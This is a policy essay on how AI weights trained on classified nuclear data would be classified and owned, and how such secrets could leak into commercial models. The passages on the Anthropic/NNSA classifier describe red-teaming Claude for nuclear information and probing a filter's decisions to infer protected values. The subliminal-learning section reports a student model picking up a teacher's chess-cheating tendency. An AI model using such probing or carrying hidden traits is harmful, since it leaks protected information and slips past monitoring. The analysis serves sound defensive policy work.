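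The case therefore sets little precedent for how to classify bulk data. Parker's apology was about Lee's detention, and the plea did not require anyone to decide whether a PARD file counted as Secret. The case does show how hard it is to bring such a question to trial. Reno and Freeh said the government accepted the plea partly because an early ruling by Parker would have exposed weapons information in open court. If someone stole a nuclear-trained model, prosecutors might have to prove what its weights contained, and the most convincing way would be to show the jury its answers.

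### Comparing a code with a model

Some parts of a weapons code have close counterparts in a language model, but the weights do not match any one of them.

| Part of a weapons code | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Can the laboratory keep it separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The software that runs the model | Yes |
| Data tables | Facts the model has learned | Not after ordinary training |
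| Input file | The prompt, including any retrieved documents | Yes |
| Output | The answers | Yes |

The weights can be seen as the output of another program, the training software, which takes in a base model and an archive and produces a new set of weights. If the archive is classified, the new weights resemble a PARD printout, a mass of numbers that may have a few secrets spread thinly through it. The 130-gigabyte copy of Chandler's largest model is about 160 times the size of everything Lee put on tape.

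Given enough time, a reviewer could read a PARD printout, because every number had a meaning, such as the temperature at a particular place and time. A single model weight usually has no such meaning, so adding reviewers would not make the weights readable. Reviewers could, however, ask the model questions, which they could not do with a printout.

A thief could also question a model trained on weapons data. Lee's defense argued that anything critical in his files was buried in a virtually indecipherable mass of harmless data. That argument has some force for a printout but is much weaker for a model, because the user doesn't have to know where in the files the secret is. At the bail hearing, Younger warned about the files in the hands of "someone that knew how to use them". A model that takes questions in English requires less skill, at least to get an answer.

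Judging a trained model's answer may require more skill than judging a design code's output. An input deck contains exact dimensions, and a design code solves the same equations every time. A model might reproduce a dimension only roughly, or output a false one with a fluent explanation. For some purposes, one stolen input deck could be more useful than a model trained on a thousand of them.

Richter could grade Lee's files because the codes, data and designs were in separate files. He would have considered the case much less serious if the tapes had held only source codes. Ordinary training makes this kind of grading impossible because it mixes the secret material into the same weights that make the model work. An adapter keeps the secret material separate. The base model is like a public program, and the adapter is like a secret file that authorized staff load into it. Merging the adapter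 into the base model removes that separation.

Design codes are not perfectly separable either, because of calibration. Suppose the lighthouse authority secretly measures how far away ships can see its lamps, finds that the formula gives distances that are slightly too short, and changes the formula's constant from 3.57 to 3.9. Anyone who then reads the source code learns something about the secret measurements, even though the code contains none of them. Training works in much the same way, by adjusting numbers until the results fit the data. A calibrated design code is probably the closest precedent for trained weights, and the laboratories protect such codes as classified. But a design code's programmers may be able to identify the constants they adjusted and the experiments they used, which nobody can do for billions of weights.

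### Which treatment fits

The simplest rule would be to classify the weights at the level of the data used to train them. The 1999 manual treated disks and tapes similarly, requiring removable media to carry the marking of the computer system they came from unless a reviewer had cleared them or an approved program had produced them. Under that rule, a drive of weights from a Secret/Restricted Data machine would be Secret/Restricted Data, whatever the model had learned. The rule would be easy to apply and would not require anyone to guess what a model has memorized. It would also classify many weights that contain no secrets, perhaps indefinitely.

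A second approach is to classify weights by what people can extract from them. The manual's exception for approved programs gives this some support. It allowed output to skip individual review if it came from a "tested program verified to produce consistent results", which staff then had to keep checking statistically. A program that reports only whether a simulation finished might qualify, but a language model is a poor candidate because it can write almost anything and a small change in the question can change the answer. The exception also applied to output, so it would fit a model's answers better than its weights.

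Extraction tests are better at showing that a file needs more protection than at showing that it needs less. Lee's files likewise received higher markings once specialists examined them. Failing to extract a secret from a model does not prove that the model contains no secrets.

The third approach is to protect the weights provisionally until someone reviews them, as PARD was meant to do for printouts. Under the department's current rules, staff likewise protect unreviewed material as a working paper. A derivative classifier must review it if it leaves the group that produced it, goes into a permanent file, or stays with the group for more than 180 days.

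However, the 180 days start again with each change, so a laboratory that retrained its model every five months could keep it for years without a review, as long as the model stayed within the group. PARD's history shows why this would be a problem. Some of the files Lee copied in 1993 apparently kept their old marking until 1999, and nobody examined them properly until there was a criminal investigation.

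The precedent best supports combining the first and third approaches. The laboratory would provisionally protect the weights at the level of their training data and set a review date that retraining could not postpone. Extraction test results could justify raising the level but would rarely be good enough to justify lowering it. The training software should attach the marking automatically, given how easily Lee changed the labels on his files.

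This would be inconvenient but manageable for a laboratory, which already has cleared staff and guarded rooms. It would be harder for the company that supplied the base model, because its engineers might need Q clearances to open a file that was almost entirely their own work.

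## Who owns weights trained under the Pentagon and Genesis Mission agreements

Classifying a model's weights does not make the government their owner. If a laboratory trains a company's model on Restricted Data, the company may still own most of the resulting weights, even though few of its staff could legally access them. No public contract settles who would own them, so the closest guidance comes from ordinary procurement rules, the Pentagon's recent agreements with AI companies and some old provisions of the Atomic Energy Act.

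### Four things that can have different owners

Suppose a company licenses a closed model to Los Alamos. Staff at Triad National Security, the contractor that runs the laboratory for NNSA, then train the model on old weapons reports using a government supercomputer. The base weights, the reports, the changes to the weights from training, and the model's answers could each have a different owner.

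| Item | Likely owner | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The company | It licensed the model and did not sell it |
| Classified reports | Mostly the government | Contractors wrote most of them under government contracts |
| Changed weights or adapter | Unclear without the license | The laboratory's contract and the company's license may conflict |
| Answers | Probably the government | The laboratory produced them while working for the government |

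The company's claim to the base weights rests mainly on its contract and trade secret law. Copyright may not help much, because American copyright protects only works by human authors and a computer calculated the weights. Trade secret protection lasts only while the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, so the company has a strong reason to control every copy.

The Department of Energy's standard contract for running a laboratory gives the government ownership of technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract. That probably covers most of the archive. But an old report might include a supplier's proprietary drawings, which the government can use but may not be allowed to share.

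Ownership of the changed weights is harder to determine. Triad's staff produced them under the laboratory contract, which favors the government. But a fully retrained model still contains nearly everything in the company's original, and the license might give the company ownership of anything derived from its model. Two contracts with different parties could therefore assign the same file to two owners. Chandler largely avoids this problem because Meta's license for Llama 3 lets people own the modifications they make.

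AI companies commonly let business customers own the answers they get, so disputes are less likely over the answers than over the weights. An answer that contains Restricted Data is classified no matter who owns it. Owning the supercomputer probably doesn't give the government title to the weights, but it does give the government possession of them, which could matter more in a dispute.

### Why an adapter is easier to assign

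An adapter keeps the changes in a separate file, whose size depends on its rank, the number of columns in table B and of rows in table A. For one table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 contains

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers

The original table has 16,777,216 numbers, 128 times as many as the adapter. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 262 kilobytes and the original table about 33.6 megabytes. A large model has hundreds of tables, and engineers can attach a separate pair of smaller tables to each.

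A contract can then list the company's model and the adapter as separate files and name an owner for each. The company can use a cryptographic fingerprint to check that nobody has altered its file. The government can keep, copy or destroy the adapter without affecting the company's property.

Separate ownership is harder after full retraining, though not impossible. Engineers could subtract the old weights from the new ones and store the differences in a file that the government owns. But that file would have as many numbers as the model, and the laboratory would normally run the combined file. The combined file contains the company's trade secrets and perhaps the government's nuclear secrets, so neither side could safely give the other a copy.

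Even an adapter depends partly on the company's model. Training calculates B and A to correct one particular set of weights, so they would probably be useless with a different model. A company could therefore argue that the adapter derives from its model and that the license covers it. Even if the government won that argument, it might be unable to use the adapter if its license to the base model ran out.

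### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon's public plan for classified training is more developed than NNSA's, but it concerns military intelligence, not nuclear weapons data. MIT Technology Review reported the plan in March 2026, citing a defense official. According to The Decoder's account, the training would happen in accredited data centers, where staff would combine a copy of a company's model with classified data such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would first test how well models perform after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had allowed training only for older image-recognition models and on commercially available data.

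The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the training data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives the same terms. Neither account says who would own the trained copy of the model. The government already owns the data, and training a model on a document does not transfer title to the document. If the contracts settle only who owns the data, a company could argue that it owns the trained copy because it is still a copy of the company's model, regardless of the data used to train it.

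Owning the weights does not solve the need-to-know problem either. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a single model for the whole department could give staff information above their clearance.

Later announcements concern using models, not training them. DW reported on agreements in May 2026 to deploy AI from seven companies on classified networks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in September. There appears to be no public confirmation that the classified training has begun.

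### What the 2025 contracts reveal

The Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept, a news site, later sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the contracts provide for the companies to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do. In return, the Pentagon may give them briefings on military operations and "benchmarks datasets", which are sets of questions for testing a model. A company can learn a good deal from seeing which questions its model gets wrong, even if the government owns the test.

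The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. That phrase suggests changes to the models, but it could also include better instructions, new filters or a different search system, not all of which would change the weights.

A document from early 2026 lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The version that OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading, but all the text beneath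 it is redacted. The parties therefore probably agreed to some work on special military models, but the public cannot tell who owns the results or whether OpenAI may reuse them.

The Intercept's articles quote no clause on data rights, though the redacted pages may well contain one. Such a clause would matter more here than in most government contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the four awards were "other transactions". These are agreements for research and prototypes that are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rules for contracts. Each side has whatever rights it negotiated, and no standard clause applies if the parties did not agree on who owns a retrained model.

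Standard clauses might not settle the matter either. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* explains that procurement rules treat databases differently from software. A civilian agency can get broad rights to use a contractor's database within the government merely because the contractor used it to perform the contract, while the Pentagon gets such rights only if the contractor delivers the database. Training datasets count as databases, but weights are harder to classify because they are stored as a table of numbers, like a database, and run to get answers, like software. A company would be wise to settle this question when negotiating with the Energy Department, which is a civilian agency.

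### Who may retrain the model

The Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on intellectual property in AI programs advises contracting officers to plan "how rights to training data, model weights, and supporting documentation will be secured" if a program will retrain models. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope (2026) counts nine references to retraining in the guidance's 15 pages. The guidance treats the government's ability to maintain a model or change its behavior as dependent on access to the weights.

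Trope's main criticism is that the guidance never specifies who will do the retraining. It could be the company, the Pentagon or one of the company's competitors, and a company might agree to do the work itself but refuse to let a competitor do it. The Pentagon may also be unable to explain why it wants a model retrained, because the reason is classified and the company's negotiators lack clearances. The company could then sign away rights without knowing what it had agreed to.

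The Pentagon's concern comes from experience with aircraft. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, on weapon systems that the armed forces had bought without the rights to the technical data for maintaining them. The Air Force wanted to be able to repair its C-17 transport planes at its own depots, but some suppliers declined to provide the data it needed.

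The government is in a still weaker position when it uses a model as an online service, because it never holds the weights. OpenAI explains in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) that its models will run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff involved. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that this control may protect the company better than its contract does, because a filter can stop a use before it happens, while a legal dispute usually comes afterwards. She also notes that a January 2026 Pentagon memo calls for models without company policies that limit lawful military uses, so officials may not tolerate such filters for long.

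The arrangement at Los Alamos is nearly the reverse, because the laboratory holds o3's weights. OpenAI probably has less practical control over them there than in its own cloud, although its agreement with the laboratory might restrict what staff may do with them. The Pentagon's contracts and memo do not govern NNSA, which is part of a different department and negotiates its own terms. But the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a similar rule for civilian contracts, so the two departments' terms could become more alike.

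### What the Genesis Mission order requires

The most relevant instructions for the Energy Department are in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, of November 2025. In it, Trump (2025) ordered the Secretary of Energy to build a platform for training scientific models on federal data, in partnership with companies and universities. The Secretary must also develop standard agreements for using data and sharing models, and set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of intellectual property that the mission produces. Outside partners who use the platform must comply with classification and export control rules.

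The order therefore leaves the ownership question to the Secretary. It sets deadlines for many other tasks, such as 120 days to identify the first datasets and models, but none for the ownership policies. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The policies are to cover property "developed under the Mission", which would include an adapter but presumably not the base model that a company brought.

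The order mentions one existing kind of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, in which a laboratory and a company work on a project together. The company can usually keep its own staff's inventions and take an option on an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions. The government keeps the right to use both sets of inventions, and the parties can withhold the resulting data from the public for up to five years. These terms fit nuclear-trained weights badly, because Restricted Data has no expiry date and a company cannot commercialize weights that it may not show to customers.

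In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced collaboration agreements for the Genesis Mission with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The department's order on generative AI, which took effect the same month, deals mainly with protecting data. The department appears to have no public policy on who owns weights trained on classified data. The President's order on the mission requires an annual report on its partnerships, the first of which was due by November 24, 2026. That report would be a natural place to summarize the ownership terms.

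### Inventions and compensation under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act gives private owners of nuclear inventions much weaker rights than ordinary patent law does. Section 151 prohibits patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. An inventor can patent something that has other uses, but the patent gives no rights against its use in a weapon. Congress also revoked existing patents to the same extent and promised their owners just compensation.

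Section 152 gives the department any invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, if someone made or conceived it under a contract or other arrangement with the department or for its benefit. This applies even if the department paid nothing, though it can waive its claim. The later Bayh-Dole Act lets many contractors keep inventions they make with federal money, but it allows an exception for the department's weapons laboratories.

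This affects who owns inventions made while training or using the model, but not who owns the weights file, which is not an invention in the patent sense. If a company engineer helping with the training at Los Alamos thought of a better way to simulate plutonium, the department would probably own that idea. A general improvement in how language models learn is less likely to be covered, but "useful in" is a broad phrase. Such an improvement might be worth more to the company than the whole contract, so its lawyers would want a waiver before the engineer left for Los Alamos.

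A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law. If an AI agent found a new component design without enough human contribution, there might be no patent to own, but the design could still be Restricted Data. The Genesis Mission's ownership policies are supposed to cover innovations from "AI-directed experiments", so the Secretary will eventually have to address such cases.

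The Act provides for a Patent Compensation Board to consider claims for payment. The department must consider how useful, novel and important an invention is when setting a royalty, and how far it was developed with federal money. The amounts have not always been large. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission paid $300,000 for a patent by Enrico Fermi and his colleagues on slowing neutrons, a method the plutonium program had depended on.

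These provisions mostly compensate people for patent rights, so they would do little for a company whose main asset is a trade secret. The company could instead argue that the government had taken its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. The argument would be hard to win if the company had agreed to the training, because the company would still have its original weights and classification would, if anything, keep the new ones more secret. The argument would be much stronger if the department classified a commercial model the company had trained by itself and was already selling.

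### SILEX, a private technology that became Restricted Data

The department has classified a private company's technology before. SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation) is a method of enriching uranium that Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed in Sydney in the 1990s. In 1996 the company licensed it to USEC, an American enrichment company, and the Australian and American governments then negotiated an agreement that let the technology move between their countries under protection.

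In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced that certain "privately generated" information about Silex Systems' laser enrichment process was Restricted Data. This is the only publicly known case of the department using that power on a private technology. The department did not buy the process or take it over. Silex Systems licensed the technology to General Electric in 2006, and since 2021 it has owned 51% of Global Laser Enrichment, which is trying to commercialize the process in the United States. Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, owns the other 49%.

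SILEX is good evidence that Restricted Data can also be commercial property. Silex Systems is listed on the Australian stock exchange, so its shareholders own part of a technology whose details most of them may never legally see. The company can earn money from the process, but it needs government approval to transfer the secret parts. The change of ownership in 2021 also needed approval from the US government.

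The SILEX case is weaker evidence about who would own a nuclear-trained model. Silex's scientists worked out the secret themselves, but a laboratory's model would get its secrets from government files. The company that made the base model would therefore have no comparable claim to them. SILEX is closer to the case of a commercial model that works out a nuclear secret from public sources. Even then, Silex is in an easier position than a chatbot company, because a uranium enrichment plant has few customers, all of whom expect strict controls, while a chatbot company has millions who do not.

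### Owning the weights without being allowed to use them

Suppose the parties agree in writing that the company owns the base weights of a model at Los Alamos and the government owns the changes. After full retraining, the company's share would still be part of a combined file in a secure area, where Triad engineers could use the model every day without owning any of it. To check that the laboratory was following the license, the company would have to send an auditor with a Q clearance, and the government would decide whether the auditor had a need-to-know. The company's owners would have to take the auditor's word for much of what the auditor found.

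Moving the file would require permission under both the classification rules and the license. The classification rules might let Los Alamos send a copy to Livermore, where staff have the same clearances, but the license might allow the file at only one site. The license might also entitle the company to a copy of any improved version, but sending it could still be a crime, whoever owned the file.

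The government has a version of the C-17 problem. It could own an adapter, store it securely and have every clearance needed to read it, yet have no right to run the base model. A three-year license would poorly suit a weapons program that lasts for decades. The laboratory would do better to insist on permanent rights to the exact version it trained, including the right to keep running it if the company closes or is sold.

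The company would want something in return, perhaps a ban on studying the base weights to build a rival model and the right to have a cleared auditor watch the laboratory destroy the last copy. Both sides would need to agree on these terms before training begins, because afterwards the government would have the only copies of the trained weights and the company would be negotiating over something it could not inspect.

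## The Anthropic nuclear classifier and other routes into commercial models

Even if a company never gets to inspect the weights that a laboratory trains on nuclear secrets, knowledge from those secrets could still reach its commercial products. NNSA deliberately arranged one such transfer when it helped Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, build a classifier to identify conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Here, "classifier" means a program that sorts text into categories, not a derivative classifier who reviews documents.

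### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

The work began in April 2024 with red teaming, in which NNSA's experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to give them dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they worked in a top secret environment and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators" meant to distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that its team could receive, but does not say which level. Since the resulting program runs on commercial conversations, NNSA presumably considered the indicators safe to use outside classified networks.

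The classifier was hard to test because NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic needed to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

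The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. The only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so if h is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 × h = 0.038

and h is about 73%. In real use the harmful share must be tiny, which makes false alarms much more important. Suppose the test had 400 prompts, of which about 108 were benign. Getting no false alarms in 108 tries is consistent with a true rate of nearly 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, probably far more than the number of real attempts.

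Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This was a fairly easy test, because the prompts were deliberately concerning, while a careful weapons program would try to sound innocent. Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). These results therefore predate the company's 2026 dispute with the government and may not describe the current system.

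The classifier differs from training on secrets mainly because officials chose what information Anthropic received and could read all of it first. NNSA could leave out a doubtful indicator and accept a slightly worse classifier. When a laboratory trains a model on an archive, nobody chooses which facts end up in the weights. The classifier is also separate from Claude, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the indicators changed Claude's weights.

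### What the classifier's decisions could reveal

Anyone who can see a filter's decisions can learn something about the information it protects. Suppose the lighthouse authority wants to hide the number of steps at Corrin Point and gives a company a badly designed rule that flags any guess above the true number. A user who knows that the number is between 1 and 256 could find it in eight guesses, because each decision can halve the remaining range and 2⁸ = 256. If the rule flagged only the exact number, the user would need up to 255 guesses, which a program could still make easily.

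NNSA's indicators probably do not work like this, because distinguishing weapons development from reactor engineering depends more on broad topics than on exact values. Broad indicators could still reveal something. If the classifier flagged questions about one obscure material but not the same questions about another, an expert might infer which one matters to officials. That would come close to the kind of confirmation the Department of Energy forbids its staff to give.

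NNSA could include some technical dead ends among the indicators, so that a flag would not show that an idea works. Anthropic could also hide the classifier's decisions from users. Anthropic describes using the classifier for monitoring, so a user may see no immediate response to a flag, although they could still learn slowly from suspensions, losing an account each time. Neither measure would help much if someone stole the classifier and tested millions of phrases in private, so the number of companies with a copy matters. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. Sharing the approach need not involve sharing the indicators themselves.

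### Reusing trained weights or adapters

Secrets could also reach a commercial model without any official approving it. No public report appears to describe this happening with Restricted Data, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments and from how the companies and the government work together.

The most direct route would be for a company to build its next product from model weights that a laboratory had trained. An engineer might use the wrong version of a model, or merge a laboratory's adapter into a commercial model because it improved the model's performance on physics. Anything the weights had memorized from the laboratory's data could then appear in answers to the public.

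An adapter might reveal something about its training data even if nobody merged it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits a model has picked up by comparing its adapter with directions in the base model that correspond to particular words. It also cites Goel and colleagues, who trained a program to describe what a model learned in fine-tuning from the changes in its weights. A company with both the base model and the adapter could try these methods, though identifying a general trait is presumably much easier than recovering the exact dimensions of a weapon component.

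Physical separation is the main barrier. A company can send a model into a classified facility on a drive that never comes out. The Pentagon's plan to train separate military copies would work similarly. Chandler's largest model fills 130 gigabytes, so removing a full model unnoticed would be difficult. But an adapter with 20 million weights, at two bytes each, fills only 40 megabytes.

The company could also record which file each commercial model started from and check the file's fingerprint. That would prove that the starting weights were clean, but not that all the later training data was.

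### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies often do this to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. If a classified teacher writes that Corrin Point has 214 steps, the student can learn the number without access to the archive. The student can also train on the teacher's probabilities, such as 90% for "214" and 3% for "215", which give it more information than the chosen word alone.

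The laboratories can block this route by treating every answer from a nuclear-trained model as classified until a reviewer clears it. But they might want to release answers about harmless subjects such as programming, in which a reviewer would find no secrets. Experiments on subliminal learning show that such text can still pass on traits of the model that wrote it to a model trained on it.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists, and the student sometimes acquired the trait even though the lists did not mention it. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

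A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers it outputs depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Strengthening the teacher's preference for owls raises b by 0.2, which also raises a + b by 0.2 and slightly changes the teacher's numbers. A student that starts from the same weights has to raise a + b by 0.2 to match those numbers. The numbers don't show which weight changed, so training raises each by 0.1. The student therefore gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls. In a different base model, the numbers and the preference for owls might depend on separate weights, and matching the numbers would not affect the preference.

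*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether things more complicated than a favorite animal could pass between models with the same base. The student models' training data contained nothing about the task.

| What the teacher had learned | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
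| Answering in French when a prompt includes a female name | About 90,000 number lists | 0% French for male names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat in a computer chess game | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% of games before training | 58.3% | Nearly all |

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a stored fact. They taught the teacher an arbitrary formula, a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. No model could have seen this formula on the internet. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it, after which it could account for 92% of the variation in the results. The student trained on word lists and unrelated answers from the teacher, with all digits removed, and accounted for 38%. The best linear formula, fitted to the real examples, accounted for 27%, so the student had learned some of the formula's nonlinear structure.

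This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student that trained only on the teacher's chosen words accounted for none of the variation, though it learned to answer with four numbers.

Researchers have shown that preferences, skills and a hidden rule can pass through unrelated text. None of these experiments tested whether a student could state a particular fact that only its teacher knew, such as the number of steps at Corrin Point. The random formula suggests that arbitrary information can pass this way too, but the student learned it so imprecisely that a weapon dimension learned with similar accuracy might be useless.

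Facts may also transfer less easily than traits. A strong preference can influence much of what a model writes, while the number of steps in one lighthouse should have almost no effect on a list of random numbers. But the rule about French, which also applied only to certain prompts, partly transferred.

Using a different base model for the commercial product would help, but it is not a reliable barrier. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Nemotron 3 Nano, one of the models used for Chandler, on answers from the Qwen teacher that could count letters. Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

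Other work has found exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the teacher and student don't have to share initial weights, training text, size or architecture. A company's government and commercial models would probably share a base anyway, because training two large models separately is expensive. The safest rule is to keep all output from a nuclear-trained model out of commercial training, however harmless it looks.

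### Synthetic data

That rule is hard to follow if nobody knows which model wrote a text. For example, a laboratory might use a nuclear-trained model to write practice problems in unclassified physics. A university could put them online, and two years later a company could train a model on them, along with millions of other pages, without knowing that a nuclear-trained model wrote them.

Before publication, reviewers could remove any secrets they recognized. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that standard checks of training data would miss a subliminal signal. Adding random noise to the models' weights might not help either. Noise in both teacher and student increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama.

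The same experiments suggest a possible way to test datasets before release. When researchers biased the teacher by adding a fixed vector to its internal calculations, training on the teacher's data shifted a student's weights in a direction that correlated with that vector. A laboratory that knew exactly how its model differed from the base might look for a similar pattern. But training on an archive changes a model in many ways, so the pattern would probably be harder to find.

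Publishing less text should also reduce the risk. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on the rule about French using only the teacher's written number lists, the student first followed it after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers rose to 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. A few hundred physics problems would probably pass on much less. However, a small dataset is not always safe, because 11,000 written answers were enough to improve letter counting, which the student could already do a little.

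A laboratory can avoid most of the problem by having the original base model, which has never trained on the archive, write the exercises. Anthropic's synthetic test prompts were of this safer kind because they started from examples that officials had chosen to share.

### User logs and feedback

Companies can use customers' conversations to improve their models. German notes that sensitive documents given to a commercial model could end up in later training, or in a temporary cache that the provider can see. Feedback is another route, and it is easy to overlook: an engineer who reports a bad answer may attach the whole conversation, which the company may then use as an example of what to fix.

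Service members use the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified work. Its data stays inside the department's environment and is not used for training, according to Fortune (2026). A classified network is also physically separate, so a conversation could reach the company only if someone carried it out, perhaps as part of a bug report. A reviewer should check any such report before it leaves.

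Neither arrangement protects against a laboratory employee who, at home, asks an ordinary chatbot about a problem from work. The nuclear classifier might flag the conversation, but that could spread the secret further, since the flagged text would then go to the summarizing step and perhaps to human reviewers. Those reviewers might have no way of knowing that the text was classified.

### Evaluation results

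Test scores carry information about the test. Suppose NNSA asks a commercial model 100 secret questions and tells the company only how many it got right. The score has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so it can carry at most

log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits

The number of steps at Corrin Point took about 9.8 bits to memorize in the earlier example, so two scores could in principle convey it. But a company would have to design its models specially to extract a particular answer this way, and one acting in good faith would learn almost nothing specific from a total score.

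Results for each question are more dangerous, especially if the company can repeat the test. The company could then change one answer at a time and see which version NNSA marked as correct. Even ordinary product development could transfer a little information. If a company made eight versions of a model and kept the one that scored best on the secret test, that choice would transfer up to three bits of information from the test to the product, because 2³ = 8.

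NNSA can limit this by keeping the questions inside the secure environment, restricting the number of tests and reporting only coarse results. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts are looser and allow AI companies to receive military test datasets.

The less detail a company gets, the harder it is to fix a dangerous model. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), experts say that without realistic threat information, developers struggle to design good tests or decide which results count as a risk. The forum avoided the problem by studying theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian plants instead of weapons design, and it wants shared tests that use no classified information. As another compromise, NNSA drew on its red teaming to write its indicators but kept them at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use them.

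### Staff who work on both sides

Some company employees will have security clearances. OpenAI planned to have cleared researchers advise on safety at Los Alamos. The Intercept found that OpenAI's February 2026 contract amendment with the Pentagon provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff, including at combatant commands.

Telling an uncleared colleague a nuclear secret is a crime, which should deter most deliberate leaks. It is harder to stop people from using what they know. Suppose an engineer returns from a weapons laboratory to commercial work and has to choose among three published papers that disagree about the same material. The engineer knows from classified work which one is right. If the engineer adds only that paper to the training data, the commercial model becomes more accurate on a secret subject, but a reviewer would see only a public paper in the data.

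A company could keep cleared staff out of decisions about commercial training data on related subjects, at least for a few years. It would then lose useful expertise, because people who have trained models on physics archives are probably among those best able to improve a commercial model's physics. The restriction would also be hard to enforce, since much of what staff learned on the classified project would be ordinary engineering that they are free to use.

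### Leaks to companies and leaks between users

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to AI companies having any access to nuclear secrets. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she co-wrote, is mostly about using AI to license civilian nuclear plants, but it also criticizes OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories. It argues that the partnership's work would require giving OpenAI secrets, either as training data or as inputs, and that AI companies lack the expertise to classify or manage them. It adds that a model trained on nuclear data would hold some representation of the data, which outsiders might extract from its answers, and that users can get around any safeguards.

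Aalok Mehta, a former Google and OpenAI policy official, thinks a properly built system would pose very little risk of classified data reaching the public internet or going back to the AI company. He sees a bigger danger inside the government, where users with different clearances might question the same model if it were shared across the Pentagon.

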